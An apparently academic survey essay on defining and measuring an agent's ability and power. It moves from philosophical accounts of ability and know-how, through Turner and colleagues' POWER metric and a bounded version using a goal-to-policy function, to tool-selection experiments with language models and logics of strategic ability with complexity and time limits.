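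Separating specific from general ability resolves part of the dispute with Kenny. Mandelkern agrees that a lucky bullseye doesn't show that the player can hit bullseyes in general.

### Success rates

Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, builds reliability into the definition. An agent has the ability to do A if the agent does A in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to do A. The proportion is

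modal success rate = (relevant situations in which the agent intends to do A and does it) / (relevant situations in which the agent intends to do A)

An agent's modal success rate covers possible situations as well as actual ones, so the agent's track record is evidence of the rate but can differ from it. For example, a beginner who has thrown one dart and hit the bullseye has a perfect record but a low modal success rate.

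Which situations are relevant depends on the ability in question. To judge whether someone can do a handstand, one normally includes situations in which their arms are healthy, even if one arm is broken today. To judge whether they can do a handstand with a broken arm, one includes only situations in which it is broken. Jaster can therefore treat general and specific abilities as the same kind of quantity, calculated over different sets of situations. The required proportion also varies with context. Once the situations are weighted correctly, a higher proportion means a greater degree of ability.

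Kenny's verdicts follow from the account without any special rule. One lucky hit doesn't give someone a high success rate. Someone who intends to draw a red or black card almost always does so, but someone who intends to draw a red one succeeds at most half the time. This holds whether or not the order of the cards stays fixed across the situations, as long as the person's blind choice of card varies.

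But some abilities fail when the agent intends to use them. Fred sings in tune until he intends to, and then he becomes strained and goes flat. Ela has no idea how to do a handstand against a wall and fails whenever she intends to do one, but she does a perfect handstand when she intends to put her hands on the ground and kick her feet through the wall. Jaster therefore adds a weaker sense of ability, in which an agent can do something if they reliably do it when intending something else.

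Unless we limit which intentions count, measuring power by the weaker sense of ability brings back the problem with the optimal policy. For example, if the order of the cards stays fixed and the third card is red, Alice reliably draws a red card when she intends to turn over the third card. The original version avoids this problem because it covers only what the agent can do at will or on request.

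Mayr and Vetter argue in *Adaptive abilities* that existing accounts have tended to look only at whether people succeed in certain possible situations, and so have neglected adaptivity, a feature of how people exercise their abilities. A surfer, for instance, keeps adjusting to the wave. Unlike the fixed sequences of moves in the n-step version of empowerment, a policy can represent such adjustments because it makes each action depend on what the agent has observed.

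The accounts give different answers even in the simplest cases:

| Account | What a measure would track | Can Alice draw a red card? | Can Susie hit the bullseye on this throw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy, all facts known | Whether some action works | Yes | Yes, if every arm movement is an action |
| Mandelkern and colleagues | Whether the agent knows of an action that would work | Not definitely, but yes on the objective reading | Not definitely on either reading |
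| Boylan | Whether an available action settles the outcome | Neither true nor false beforehand | Neither true nor false beforehand |
| Mandelkern | Chance of success on trying | 50% likely | 0.1% likely |
| Jaster | Success rate across situations | Only if one in two is enough | Only if one in a thousand is enough |

A person can also have access to a plan that would achieve a goal, yet fail if she tries to achieve it. Mandelkern describes a lift in which someone has swapped the wires for the second and third floors. If a passenger on the ground floor tries to reach the second floor, she will end up on the third, and if she tries to reach the third, she will end up on the second. The simple conditional analysis therefore implies that she can reach neither floor, while the account that requires only that some suitable action exist implies that she can reach both, at least if the wiring counts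 among the facts.

Measures of power divide in the same way. If the two floors have independent rewards, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best policy always reaches the better floor and averages 2/3. A passenger who trusts the labels always reaches the worse floor and averages 1/3, less than the 1/2 she would average by pressing a button at random. Her empowerment is 1 bit whether or not the wires are crossed, because each button still leads to a different floor. She can influence where the lift goes, but she can't use that influence to get what she wants until she learns about the wiring.

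### Knowing how

Whether the passenger lacks know-how, and whether know-how is what separates real ability from mere opportunity, depends on what know-how is. Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something is the same as being able to do it. If so, a measure of ability already includes know-how. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that know-how is knowledge of a fact. On their view, a person knows how to do A if they know, of some way, that it is a way for them to do A.

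On Stanley and Williamson's view, someone can know how to do something without being able to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts one of their examples, a retired ski instructor who can no longer get down a slope. The instructor still seems to know how to ski and may still be able to teach others. Those who think know-how requires ability reply that the instructor can still ski in the sense that they would succeed in suitable circumstances, such as with a younger body. In a later paper, Boylan argues that the meaning of "knowing how" depends on context. It concerns what Boylan calls indicative abilities in some contexts and subjunctive abilities in others, so know-how entails ability on one reading but not on another.

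Mandelkern and colleagues hold that ability requires know-how, because an action is available only if the agent knows, under some description of the situation, that it would achieve the goal. They also require the agent to succeed when it tries. Ela is a possible counterexample, because she can do a handstand, in Jaster's weaker sense, without having any idea how. But she can't do one on request, so whether she counts as able depends again on whether ability has to respond to the agent's own goal.

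The ski instructor example is a reason for a measure of power to record knowledge and physical skill separately, because they improve in different ways. Surgery might help the instructor's knees, but a beginner needs training to improve their technique. Knowledge can also add to someone's power when they can't use it themselves. A retired instructor can enable many pupils to ski, and a measure that counts only the instructor's own skiing will miss this.

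### Wants, opportunities and resources

Theorists of social power faced the same problem when they asked what makes one person more powerful than another. Alvin Goldman (1972), in *Toward a Theory of Social Power*, starts from the idea that powerful people get what they want. Getting what one wants isn't enough, because someone who hopes for sunshine and gets it has no power over the weather. Roughly, a person has power over an issue if it would turn out the way they wanted, whichever outcome they wanted.

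This is the conditional analysis with wanting in place of trying, applied to both possible outcomes. On this analysis, the passenger in the miswired lift has no power over where she ends up, because wanting the second floor takes her to the third. It also has Lehrer's problem, because some people cannot form the relevant want.

In *Power* (1987), Peter Morriss distinguishes ability from what he calls ableness. Poor people have the ability to eat caviar, since they are physically capable of it, but they are not able to eat it, because they can't afford it. Ableness is close to specific ability, and the conditions it requires include social and economic ones. Morriss argues that the right concept depends on why one is asking. People ask about power to predict what others might do to them, to hold someone responsible, or to judge a society, and these purposes may call for different measures.

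Morriss also warns against mistaking power for what gives rise to it. Drawing on Kenny, he calls this the vehicle fallacy. Whisky has the power to intoxicate because it contains alcohol, but the alcohol is not the power. Similarly, we can't tell what someone can do with their money or weapons by counting them.

Amartya Sen (1985), in *Commodities and Capabilities*, makes this step from resources to achievements explicit:

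b = fᵢ(c(x))

Here x is a bundle of goods, and c converts it into useful characteristics, such as the nutrients in food or the transport that a bicycle provides. The function fᵢ describes how person i uses those characteristics, and b is what the person achieves, such as being well nourished or getting around town. Two people can own the same bicycle and achieve different things with it if one of them has lost the use of their legs. The subscript i lets the result depend on facts about the particular agent, and POWER has no input for such facts.

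Sen measures a person's freedom by their capability set, which contains every achievement b they could reach by choosing some bundle x from the set Xᵢ of bundles they can get, and some way of using it from another set, Fᵢ. He doesn't use only the person's actual achievement because someone who fasts may eat as little as someone who is starving, even though the person who fasts could have eaten.

Sen describes Fᵢ as the ways of using goods that the person can in fact choose, so the definition itself depends on what "can" means. If Fᵢ includes every use the person's body would allow, someone who has never learned to read gets the same benefit from a library as a scholar does. If it includes only uses the person already knows, a library card adds nothing to the capability set of someone who can't read until they learn, even if the library offers free lessons.

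## Scoring power by the policies an agent would actually follow

Sen's formula has a subscript for the person who uses the goods. The version of POWER in Turner and colleagues' appendix has a similar input for the agent.

### From goals to policies

They describe the agent by a goal-to-policy function, pol, which takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns a policy. A perfect planner's pol returns an optimal policy for every reward function. The coin-flipping robot's pol returns the same coin flips whatever the goal. The bounded version of POWER is

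POWER_pol(s, γ) = E[ (1 − γ) × V(s′; R, pol(R, γ)) ]

To calculate it, one first draws a reward function R from the distribution D. The function pol turns R into a policy, which picks an action in state s. The world moves to the next state s′ according to the true transition probabilities. V is the total discounted reward the agent collects from s′ on if it keeps following the same policy, and multiplying by 1 − γ turns this total into a weighted average reward per step. E is the average over these draws.

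The formula keeps the two corrections from the original. Starting the count at s′ leaves out the reward of the agent's current state and removes the need to divide by γ. If pol returns an optimal policy for every reward function, the result is ordinary POWER. At γ = 1 the total can be infinite, so Turner and colleagues take the limit as the discount rate approaches 1, which gives the long-run average reward per step.

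The formula gives the same scores as before: 2/3 for the planner in Right 1, 1/2 for the coin-flipper, and 1/3 for the passenger who trusts the labels in the miswired lift. Any policy that ignores the goal scores 1/2 when all states have independent uniform rewards, because each state it visits is worth 1/2 on average. A score above 1/2 means the agent's response to its goal helps, and a score below 1/2 means it does harm.

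The score doesn't depend on why an agent falls short. Someone who lacks the code to the safe gets the same score as someone who has the note about π but can't compute the digits. Whoever calculates the score needs the true transition probabilities, but the agent doesn't have to know them.

Varying the goal also separates an agent's limits from its preferences. The footballer in front of an open goal will only shoot, but pol also covers what the player would do with the ball if they wanted something else. In the 2020 talk, TurnTrout suggested that this lets us make sense of power even if everyone will take only one course of action. We can treat each person as running an algorithm and ask how well that algorithm would do with other goals.

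### An agent with too many actions to try

Turner and colleagues illustrate the measure with an agent that has 10^(10^10) actions (1 followed by ten billion zeros). From the start, half the actions lead to a first branch and half to a second. On the first branch, half the actions lead to end state A and half to end state B. On the second, one action leads to end state C, one to D, and the rest to E. The agent stays in an end state forever, so at γ = 1 only the end state's reward counts.

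The agent has a simulator of this environment but knows nothing about it in advance, so it starts by trying actions at random. It soon learns how to reach A, B and E, but it will almost certainly never find C or D. If it had tried a trillion actions every second since the Big Bang, the number of tries would have about 30 digits, while the number of possible actions has ten billion digits.

Suppose each end state has an independent reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. As before, the largest of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1), which gives most of the scores below. The third row adds an agent that has found C but not D.

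| Agent | Score at the start | Score on the first branch | Score on the second branch | Share of goals for which it takes the first branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Can reach A, B and E | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Can reach A, B, C and E | 4/5 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Optimal | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 2/5 |

The optimal agent has more power on the second branch, where it can choose among three end states instead of two. The agent that can reach only A, B and E has more power on the first branch, since the second gives it no choice. Turner and colleagues call an action power-seeking if it leads on average to a state with a higher score. Taking the first branch is therefore power-seeking for the partly informed agent, but it reduces the optimal agent's power.

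Their choices differ too. The partly informed agent takes the first branch whenever A or B is the best of the three end states it can reach, which happens for 2/3 of reward functions. The optimal agent takes the second branch whenever C, D or E is the best of all five, which happens for 3/5. They take different branches only when the optimal agent goes to C or D and the partly informed agent goes to A or B. This happens for 4/15 of reward functions (about 27%), enough to change which branch is chosen for most reward functions.

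A reversal in scores does not always reverse the agent's choices. Even for optimal agents, Turner and colleagues give an environment where one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. The second action is a shorter route to end states that the agent could reach through either action. Later theorems by Turner and Tadepalli deal with the choices of limited agents more generally.

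The branch scores assume that an agent with a random goal is placed on a branch rather than choosing it. Partly informed agents that choose the second branch do so because E is the best end state they can reach. They collect 3/4 on average, as do those that choose the first branch. An observer who recorded only where these agents went and what they collected would see no difference between the branches. To find the difference, the observer would have to place agents on each branch regardless of their goals.

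Turner and colleagues conclude that a bounded agent can gain power by improving pol or by moving to states where its existing pol scores higher. This doesn't settle whether a measure of the agent's power should count an improvement before it happens.

### When more options leave an agent worse off

One of the main results about POWER is that, for most distributions over goals, a state has at least as much POWER as another if its options include a copy of all the other state's options. The second branch includes a copy of the first, since two of its three end states can stand in for A and B. The partly informed agent's scores show that this result fails for the bounded measure.

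Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, states the underlying principle without a distribution over goals. Each policy available from a state determines how much discounted time the agent spends taking each action in each state. If one state allows every such allocation of time that another allows, its optimal value is at least as high for every goal. Oberman treats POWER and empowerment as different ways of turning this ordering into a number, so they agree wherever it ranks two states. The principle holds because enlarging a set can't lower its maximum, but an agent that doesn't find the maximum may do worse with the larger set.

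Suppose an agent faces N unlabelled buttons, each leading to a different outcome, and has time to try k of them. Whichever outcome it wants, its chance of finding the right button is k/N. With 10 buttons and 5 tries, the chance is 1/2. If someone shuffles in 10 more buttons that lead to new outcomes, the chance of achieving a given old goal drops to 1/4. An optimal agent can achieve any of the old goals both before and after the change.

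The bounded agent also gains a 1/4 chance of reaching each new outcome, where before it had none. Its chances across all goals still add up to 5, because it still gets five tries. The new buttons spread that total over more goals, so whether they make the agent less powerful depends on how much weight the new goals have. By contrast, the optimal agent's total doubles from 10 to 20.

The type of goal matters as well. If every outcome has an independent uniform reward and the agent can keep the best outcome it has tried, it averages k/(k + 1) however many buttons there are. More buttons then make no difference to it. They do harm when a goal requires one particular outcome and the agent can't tell old buttons from new ones. An agent that knew which buttons were new could ignore them. (Turner and colleagues' pol returns policies that depend only on the current state, so a model of this agent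 has to include in the state a record of the buttons already pressed.)

Language models that use software tools show a similar effect. At each step, the model chooses from a list of tools, such as one that looks up a customer and one that cancels an order. *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 either all 128 tools or five that a separate program picked as likely next steps. The model chose the right tool 57.2% of the time from the full list and 61.9% of the time from the short one. Short lists improved accuracy in 21 of the 24 combinations of six environments and four models, though they could not have improved the accuracy of a model that always chose correctly from the full list.

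The program had learned from successful past runs, so its short lists also gave the model information about which tools tend to come next, and the test doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer options. The benefit also vanished when GPT-5.4 worked through whole requests on its own. It succeeded 58.3% of the time with short lists and 58.2% with the full list. *JTPRO* (2026) comes closer to doubling the buttons by comparing sets of 500 and 1,000 tools. It finds that models choose the right tool less often from the larger set, though they remain good at filling in the details once they have chosen correctly.

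Anthropic tested its Claude models on large tool libraries, both with every tool loaded at the start and with a search function that loaded tools on demand. Searching raised the accuracy of Opus 4 from 49% to 74%, and of the later Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. The models could reach the same tools either way, so an optimal-policy measure would give the two arrangements about the same score. The better model gained less from the search function, which fits the idea that extra options harm an agent less as its policy improves, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

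### Agents with no place to put a goal

After the 2020 talk, Daniel Filan questioned whether agents are functions of goals at all. A learning algorithm takes a goal and a history of observations, but the system it produces may not take a goal as input. A trained Atari player, for example, just plays Atari. Its neural network might contain a goal, and changing a few numbers might redirect it, but this isn't obvious. Turner replied that dividing a person into a goal and an algorithm is a useful abstraction for understanding what people mean by power, even if it isn't literally true. He agreed that the problem would be serious for anyone applying the measure to an actual system.

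The bounded measure does give strange results for such a system. If the Atari player does the same thing whatever reward function we draw, its pol is constant. With independent uniform rewards, it then scores 1/2 in every state however well it plays, the same as a coin-flipper or a switched-off robot.

We can't work out an agent's pol by watching it unless we make further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their "planner" is a function from reward functions to policies, the same kind of function as pol. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. So knowing exactly what a person would do in every state is not enough to tell what they want or how well they plan.

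For example, suppose the robot in Right 1 always stays there. Three explanations fit this behaviour equally well. The robot may be a perfect planner that prefers Right 1, which gives it a score of 2/3. It may do the same thing whatever its goal, which gives it 1/2. Or it may prefer Right 2 and reliably do the opposite of what its goal requires, which gives it 1/3.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. A planner that ignores the reward function is among the simplest explanations of the policy. Reversing both the planner and the reward function gives another explanation about as complex as the original. So an observer has to assume something about what the agent wants or how rational it is.

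This difficulty is much smaller if we can give the agent different goals and watch what it does with each. Zero-shot reinforcement learning systems make this possible, because they explore an environment without reward and then return a policy almost at once when given a reward function. Ollivier (2025) explains in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* that researchers usually test these systems by drawing reward functions, running the policy returned for each, and averaging the value it obtains. This is the bounded version of POWER, apart from the corrections and an average over starting states. One of the reward distributions Ollivier studies, white noise, gives every state an independent reward, much as in the examples here.

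Unlike the agents in the safe examples, these systems can fail to take in the whole goal. They compress each reward function into a short list of numbers and follow the same policy for all reward functions with the same list. Ollivier proves that the best policy for such a group is the optimal policy for the group's average reward function. Suppose the robot in Right 1 registers only the reward of Right 1. The unseen reward of Right 2 averages 1/2, so the robot should stay if the reward of Right 1 is above 1/2 and cross otherwise. It then scores 5/8, between the coin-flipper's 1/2 and the planner's 2/3.

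*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports results from Touati and colleagues, who trained one such system on simulated control tasks. On tasks it had not seen, the system performed about 80% as well as leading methods that were trained on each task until they stopped improving. So for some systems, researchers can measure how far pol falls short of policies close to the best available.

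### Following, knowing and learning a policy

Ben Pace's question about which policies an agent can find is harder to answer, partly because it covers several policies that can differ: the one the agent would follow, the best one it knows of, and the best one it could learn in a set time. Turner and colleagues informally describe the output of pol as "the best policy which the agent knows about", but their formula works with any policy that pol returns.

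Suppose the miswired lift also goes to a fourth floor, but only if someone holds down two buttons at once. The passenger doesn't know this, though she would discover it in an hour of playing with the panel. The second, third and fourth floors have independent uniform rewards.

If she trusts the labels, she still averages 1/3. But she knows how to press either button, so the best policy she knows of averages 2/3 if we score policies by where they actually lead. After an hour of experiments, she could choose any of the three floors and average 3/4, ignoring the time spent experimenting.

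The figure of 2/3 brings back the problem with the lottery, because a lottery player knows how to buy any ticket, including the winning one. The phrase "the best policy which the agent knows about" avoids this only if it means the policy that is best given what the agent knows. That policy can still differ from the one the agent would follow. For example, Lehrer's person with the aversion to red sweets knows how to take one but wouldn't.

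The best policy an agent could learn depends on how much experience it gets, how long it can think, and how it learns. So limiting its history or search time, as Turner suggested to Pace, would produce a different pol for each limit. In the lift, the score is 1/3 with no time to experiment and 3/4 with an hour.

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) works out how much experience an agent may need to prepare for every goal. The agent explores an environment without any reward for many episodes of H steps each. It then receives a reward function and must find a policy whose value is within ε of optimal, without exploring further. With S states and A actions, the paper's method needs on the order of S²A/ε² episodes, times a power of H. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the hardest environments. An agent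 that knows its goal before it explores needs fewer episodes by a factor of S, so an agent's score can depend on whether it learns its goal before or after exploring.

The required experience grows in proportion to the number of actions, so no agent that starts without information could thoroughly explore the environment with 10^(10^10) actions, even though it has only eight states. Jin and colleagues let their agent ignore states that even the best policy would hardly ever reach, but it can't ignore C and D on those grounds, because the right action reaches each of them with certainty.

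These figures are for the worst case, and some environments are much easier. In the six-state building, each action always has the same outcome in a given state, so the robot could learn everything by trying each action once in each state. To calculate what an agent would learn, one therefore needs to know the particular environment and how the agent explores it, as well as the number of states, actions and episodes.

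### How far the choice of pol decides the answer

Someone who can choose pol freely can reach almost any conclusion. The random agent has equal power on the two branches, the partly informed agent has more on the first, and the optimal agent has more on the second. Agents that respond badly to their goals widen the range further. If an agent can reach n end states with independent uniform rewards, its score can range from 1/(n + 1), if it always ends up in the worst one, to n/(n + 1), if it always reaches the best.

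POWER already has a similar problem with its distribution over goals. In the same discussion, habryka pointed out that a distribution of goals that favour being unable to do things would not give the usual results. TurnTrout replied that one can draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution, which requires little information about which goals are reasonable. No choice of pol is equally neutral. Choosing policies at random, without regard to the goal, gives every state a score of 1/2. The optimal policy is the obvious choice that distinguishes between states without describing a particular agent.

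Oberman objects that POWER needs a distribution over goals and that it mixes control with luck, since a state that gives high reward whatever the agent does will score highly. The second objection doesn't apply to the examples here, where every state has the same distribution of rewards. But in general the bounded measure has both problems, and its dependence on pol is a third.

Even so, pol, unlike the distribution over goals, is a claim about how an agent behaves. People who disagree about it can give the agent a range of goals and see what it does. They can't do this if the agent doesn't exist yet or won't accept new goals, and then the choice of pol may be little more than a guess.

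Sometimes a rough description of the agent is enough. *General agents contain world models* assumes only a level of competence, and we can apply the same idea to rewards. Suppose an agent always obtains at least 1 − δ of the optimal reward, whatever its goal. It scores at least 3/4 × (1 − δ) on the second branch and at most 2/3 on the first. If δ is below 1/9, it therefore has more power on the second branch, as the optimal agent does. A shortfall of 20% is too large to guarantee this.

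This shortcut does not help with the partly informed agent. If its goal rewards only C, it gets no reward while the optimal agent gets all of it, so the only δ that covers all its goals is 1, which guarantees nothing. To predict which branch gives this agent more power, we need to know which goals it fails at as well as how badly it can fail.

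## Ability when strategies must be simple or fast to compute

A goal-to-policy function describes exactly what an agent would do. Logicians who study strategy describe the agent more loosely. They limit the strategies it may use, for example by complexity, and ask whether at least one allowed strategy is certain to achieve a given goal. A strategy here is a policy that can depend on everything the agent has observed so far.

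### Winning whatever the others do

The best-known of these logics is alternating-time temporal logic, which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman published in 2002. Vester (2013), in *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies*, describes its models as games with a finite number of states. In each round all the players act at the same time, and their actions together determine the next state. The logic's main operator is

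⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ

which means that the members of group A have strategies that make φ true whatever everyone else does. The goal φ might be "the safe is eventually open" or "the alarm never sounds". As in Mark Brown's account of ability, φ has to hold in every possible future that the group's strategies leave open.

Another rule is needed when information is hidden. Suppose a model of the safe has a separate starting state for each of the 10,000 codes. If a thief's strategy could depend on the state, the thief could always open the safe without knowing the code. Logicians therefore require strategies to be uniform, which means the agent must choose the same action whenever it has observed the same things.

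"Enter 4719" is a uniform strategy, and it works if the game happens to start in the state where that is the code. The thief may therefore still count as able to open the safe if strategies only have to be uniform. Vester's version also requires the strategy to succeed from every starting state that some member of the group can't distinguish from the actual one. No single entry does that, so the thief can't open the safe. Likewise, Alice can draw a red or black card from her shuffled pack but can't draw a red one, which is the result Kenny wanted.

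The operator is all-or-nothing. A thief with time to try 9,999 of the 10,000 codes lacks the ability, and so does a thief with time to try only one. *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2024) uses a graded version, in which actions can fail at random and ability means being able to achieve a goal with at least a given probability.

### Strategies short enough to remember

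A uniform strategy can still be too complicated for anyone to follow. In 2019 Wojciech Jamroga, Vadim Malvone and Aniello Murano proposed counting only *natural strategies*, which are ordered lists of rules. Each rule has a condition and an action, and the agent follows the first rule whose condition holds and whose action is available. An agent has natural strategic ability at level k if a natural strategy of length at most k is certain to achieve the goal.

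Berthon and colleagues give an example for a voter who uses an electronic voting system:

1. If you have a ballot and haven't scanned it, scan it.
2. If you haven't voted and have scanned the ballot, enter your vote.
3. If you haven't voted, have entered a vote, and don't yet know whether its signature is valid, check the signature.
4. If you haven't voted, have entered a vote, and its signature failed the check, cancel the vote.
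5. If you haven't voted, have entered a vote, and its signature passed, confirm the vote.
6. If you have voted and have an unshredded receipt, shred it.
7. Otherwise, do nothing.

The length of a strategy is the number of symbols in its conditions, not counting brackets. The first condition has four symbols: two facts, an "and" and a "not". With one possible signature and one possible receipt, the whole strategy has 36 symbols. Each further possible signature adds 21, because rules 3 to 5 must be repeated for every signature.

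The symbol count depends on the model's vocabulary as well as the plan. If the model had a single term for "ready for the signature check", rule 3's condition would shrink from nine symbols to one. The count also depends on the notation. When agents have memory, a rule's condition can be a pattern in the history, such as "I asked this person to vote and they haven't voted since". Berthon and colleagues note that a finite-state machine can be exponentially larger than a list of such rules with the same behaviour.

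A short strategy is easy to remember and follow, but it may be very hard to find. Suppose an agent has the wiring diagram for the lock with the 30-press fault, and the lock displays the number of presses so far. The agent needs at most one rule for each press, each with a one-symbol condition, so it has the ability at k = 30. However, it might have to check 10³⁰ sequences to find the right one.

*When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, December 2025) adds a resource budget b that the agent can't refill. Every action uses some of it, and only strategies that use at most b in total count. Goals can also be achieved to a degree between 0 and 1. In one example, a carrier and its escort drone share 5 units of energy, and each move by either of them uses 1. They could reach safety in three joint moves, but this would use 6 units, so the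 drone hovers while the carrier makes the last move alone. Aruta and colleagues give this two-rule plan a complexity of 2, but their definition of complexity counts symbols, and the first rule's condition alone has three.

Limits of this kind also make ability easier to check. For agents without memory and for fixed k and b, a program can try every short strategy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. But the budget counts only actions, so an agent in this model can search through 10³⁰ sequences while planning without using any of it.

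### Programs that play a whole family of games

Dima and Jamroga (2023), in *Computationally Feasible Strategies*, object that any particular limit k on a strategy's complexity is arbitrary. They see no reason why a coffee recipe of 10 symbols should be simple enough to use but one of 11 too complex. They propose examining how quickly the computation needed to choose an action grows across a family of games of increasing size.

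A strategy here is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. The program reads a description of the game and the agent's observations so far, then outputs an action. It must eventually halt on any input. For a class C of running times, an agent has C-ability if a single program achieves the goal in every game in the family and always computes each action within the time that C allows. For example, C could be polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n³, or exponential time, which allows growth like 2ⁿ.

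Dima and Jamroga illustrate this with a coffee machine that makes n cups at once. Alice and then Bob each repeatedly choose "request" or "skip". The machine counts the requests, m, and calculates the m-th Fibonacci number (in the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, …, each number is the sum of the two before it). Bob gets sugar if that number is odd. Two neighbouring Fibonacci numbers are never both even, so Bob can always get sugar by making the right last choice.

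The obvious program for calculating Fibonacci numbers takes exponential time. One that stores its intermediate results takes linear time, and there are even faster methods. Bob doesn't need to calculate the numbers at all, because every third one is even and he can count requests in threes. All these programs produce the same button presses. A slow program therefore shows only that its running time is enough. Showing that an agent needs that much time requires ruling out every faster program.

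### The satisfiability game

To find a case where more time gives an agent more ability, Dima and Jamroga turn to Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. The input is a formula such as

(x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃)

Each bracket is a clause, and the problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Here, setting x₁ and x₃ to true makes every clause true, whatever x₂ is.

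SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. SAT is also NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. Most computer scientists believe P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

Dima and Jamroga turn each formula into a game between a refuter and a verifier. The verifier knows the formula and the rules. The refuter starts by secretly choosing a clause. The verifier then goes through the variables in order, declaring each one true or false. The verifier wins as soon as a declaration makes the chosen clause true, and loses if none does.

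Suppose the verifier has decided to declare every variable true, and the refuter chooses the second clause of the example. Declaring x₁ true doesn't help, because the clause contains "not x₁". The clause doesn't contain x₂, so the game moves on to x₃, and the verifier wins by declaring it true. If the refuter had chosen the first clause, the verifier would have won at x₁.

The game is hard because the verifier doesn't know which clause the refuter has chosen. If it did, it would only have to make one entry in that clause true, and it could win even when no choice of values satisfies the whole formula. But the verifier sees only which variable comes next, so a uniform strategy gives each variable the same value whichever clause was chosen. Such a strategy always wins exactly when those values satisfy every clause. So the verifier has a winning strategy if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

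In the family of games for all satisfiable formulas, a program can try every combination of values until it finds one that works, and then answer accordingly. It can do this in exponential time, so the verifier has exponential-time ability in this family.

Suppose that some polynomial-time program also won every game in the family. Dima and Jamroga show how to use it to solve SAT:

1. Given any formula, construct its game.
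2. Let the program play the verifier once against each clause the refuter could choose.
3. Answer "satisfiable" if the program wins every time, and "unsatisfiable" otherwise.

If the formula is satisfiable, the program wins every time by assumption. If it isn't, no uniform strategy wins against every clause, so the program loses at least once. There is one play per clause, and each play is short, so the whole procedure takes polynomial time. This would imply that P = NP. So unless P = NP, the verifier can do something in exponential time that it can't do in polynomial time.

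POWER and the other optimal-policy measures don't capture this difference, because a winning strategy exists in every game of the family. Modelling what the verifier doesn't know doesn't capture it either, since the strategy works even when the verifier doesn't know the refuter's clause.

The result depends on requiring the verifier to win with certainty. If every clause has three different variables, a verifier that answers by flipping coins wins with probability 7/8, whichever clause the refuter chooses, because it fails only if all three answers are wrong. A measure based on the probability of winning would therefore show a gap of at most 1/8 between the fast and slow verifiers in these games. Dima and Jamroga consider only programs that don't use randomness, and leave randomized programs for future work.

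### One program for every game, or one for each

Dima and Jamroga say that an agent has *uniform* ability when a single program wins every game in the family. This sense of "uniform" is unrelated to uniform strategies, which treat indistinguishable situations alike. An agent has *adaptive* ability when each game has its own winning program and all these programs run within the time limit.

In the satisfiability games, the verifier has adaptive ability in polynomial time but not uniform ability, unless P = NP. It has adaptive ability because, for each satisfiable formula, some program has a satisfying choice of values written into it. That program counts how many variables have come up and outputs the next value. The proof also uses the rule that programs must halt on every input. Dima and Jamroga suspect that they could drop this rule but not the assumption that P ≠ NP.

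The motivation for adaptive ability is security. An intruder could spend months preparing an attack on the key length in use, carry it out quickly, and start again when the designer upgrades the system. Uniform ability would miss this threat because it requires a single fast attack that works for every key length. A designer who relied on it might therefore call the system secure. Adaptive ability overstates the threat, since it counts a fast attack even if preparing it would take longer than the age of the universe. Which error matters more depends on how long the target stays the same. Years of preparation may be worthwhile for a fault that a million identical locks share.

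### Why a time limit on policies excludes so little

In an MDP with finitely many states, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. A program can store this policy as a lookup table with one action for each state and read off an entry almost at once. POWER would therefore stay the same in any single environment of reasonable size if its maximum were taken only over policies that run quickly, in an effort to make it more realistic. The limit would exclude none of the optimal tables.

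Dima and Jamroga prove a similar result for games with hidden information. If a single agent in a single game has any strategy that is certain to succeed, it has one that runs in time proportional to the length of the agent's history. The program may be enormous, but its size counts as a constant because there is only one game. A time limit begins to matter only when one program has to handle infinitely many games, because a program can store a separate table for each of any finite number of games.

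The different requirements give these verdicts on the two locks:

| What being able to open it requires | Safe with a random code, one try | Lock with a 30-press fault and a wiring diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Some strategy works in the actual case | Yes | Yes |
| One strategy works in every case the agent can't tell apart | No | Yes |
| That strategy has at most 30 symbols | No | Yes |
| Each lock has its own fast program (adaptive) | No | Yes |
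| One fast program works for all such locks (uniform) | No | Only if P = NP, for a family that includes every possible circuit |

Only uniform ability reflects how hard it is to find the sequence, and it does so by comparing the lock with others. This requires choosing a family of locks, much as Jaster's account requires a set of relevant situations. The choice of family can determine whether an agent has uniform ability. For instance, if every clause in the satisfiability games has at most two entries, as in the example formula, SAT can be solved quickly and the verifier has uniform ability in polynomial time.

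### No general test for ability

Dima and Jamroga prove that no program can take any family of games, goal and time limit and always work out whether an agent has the ability. The problem is undecidable even for one agent that has only one action.

The proof starts from an arbitrary computer program T. The k-th game in the family replays the first k steps of T, and the goal is that T never reaches its final state. The agent can only idle, which takes hardly any computation, and idling succeeds in every game exactly when T runs forever. A general test for ability would therefore also determine whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. The difficulty comes entirely from the infinite family of games, since the agent has nothing to work out.

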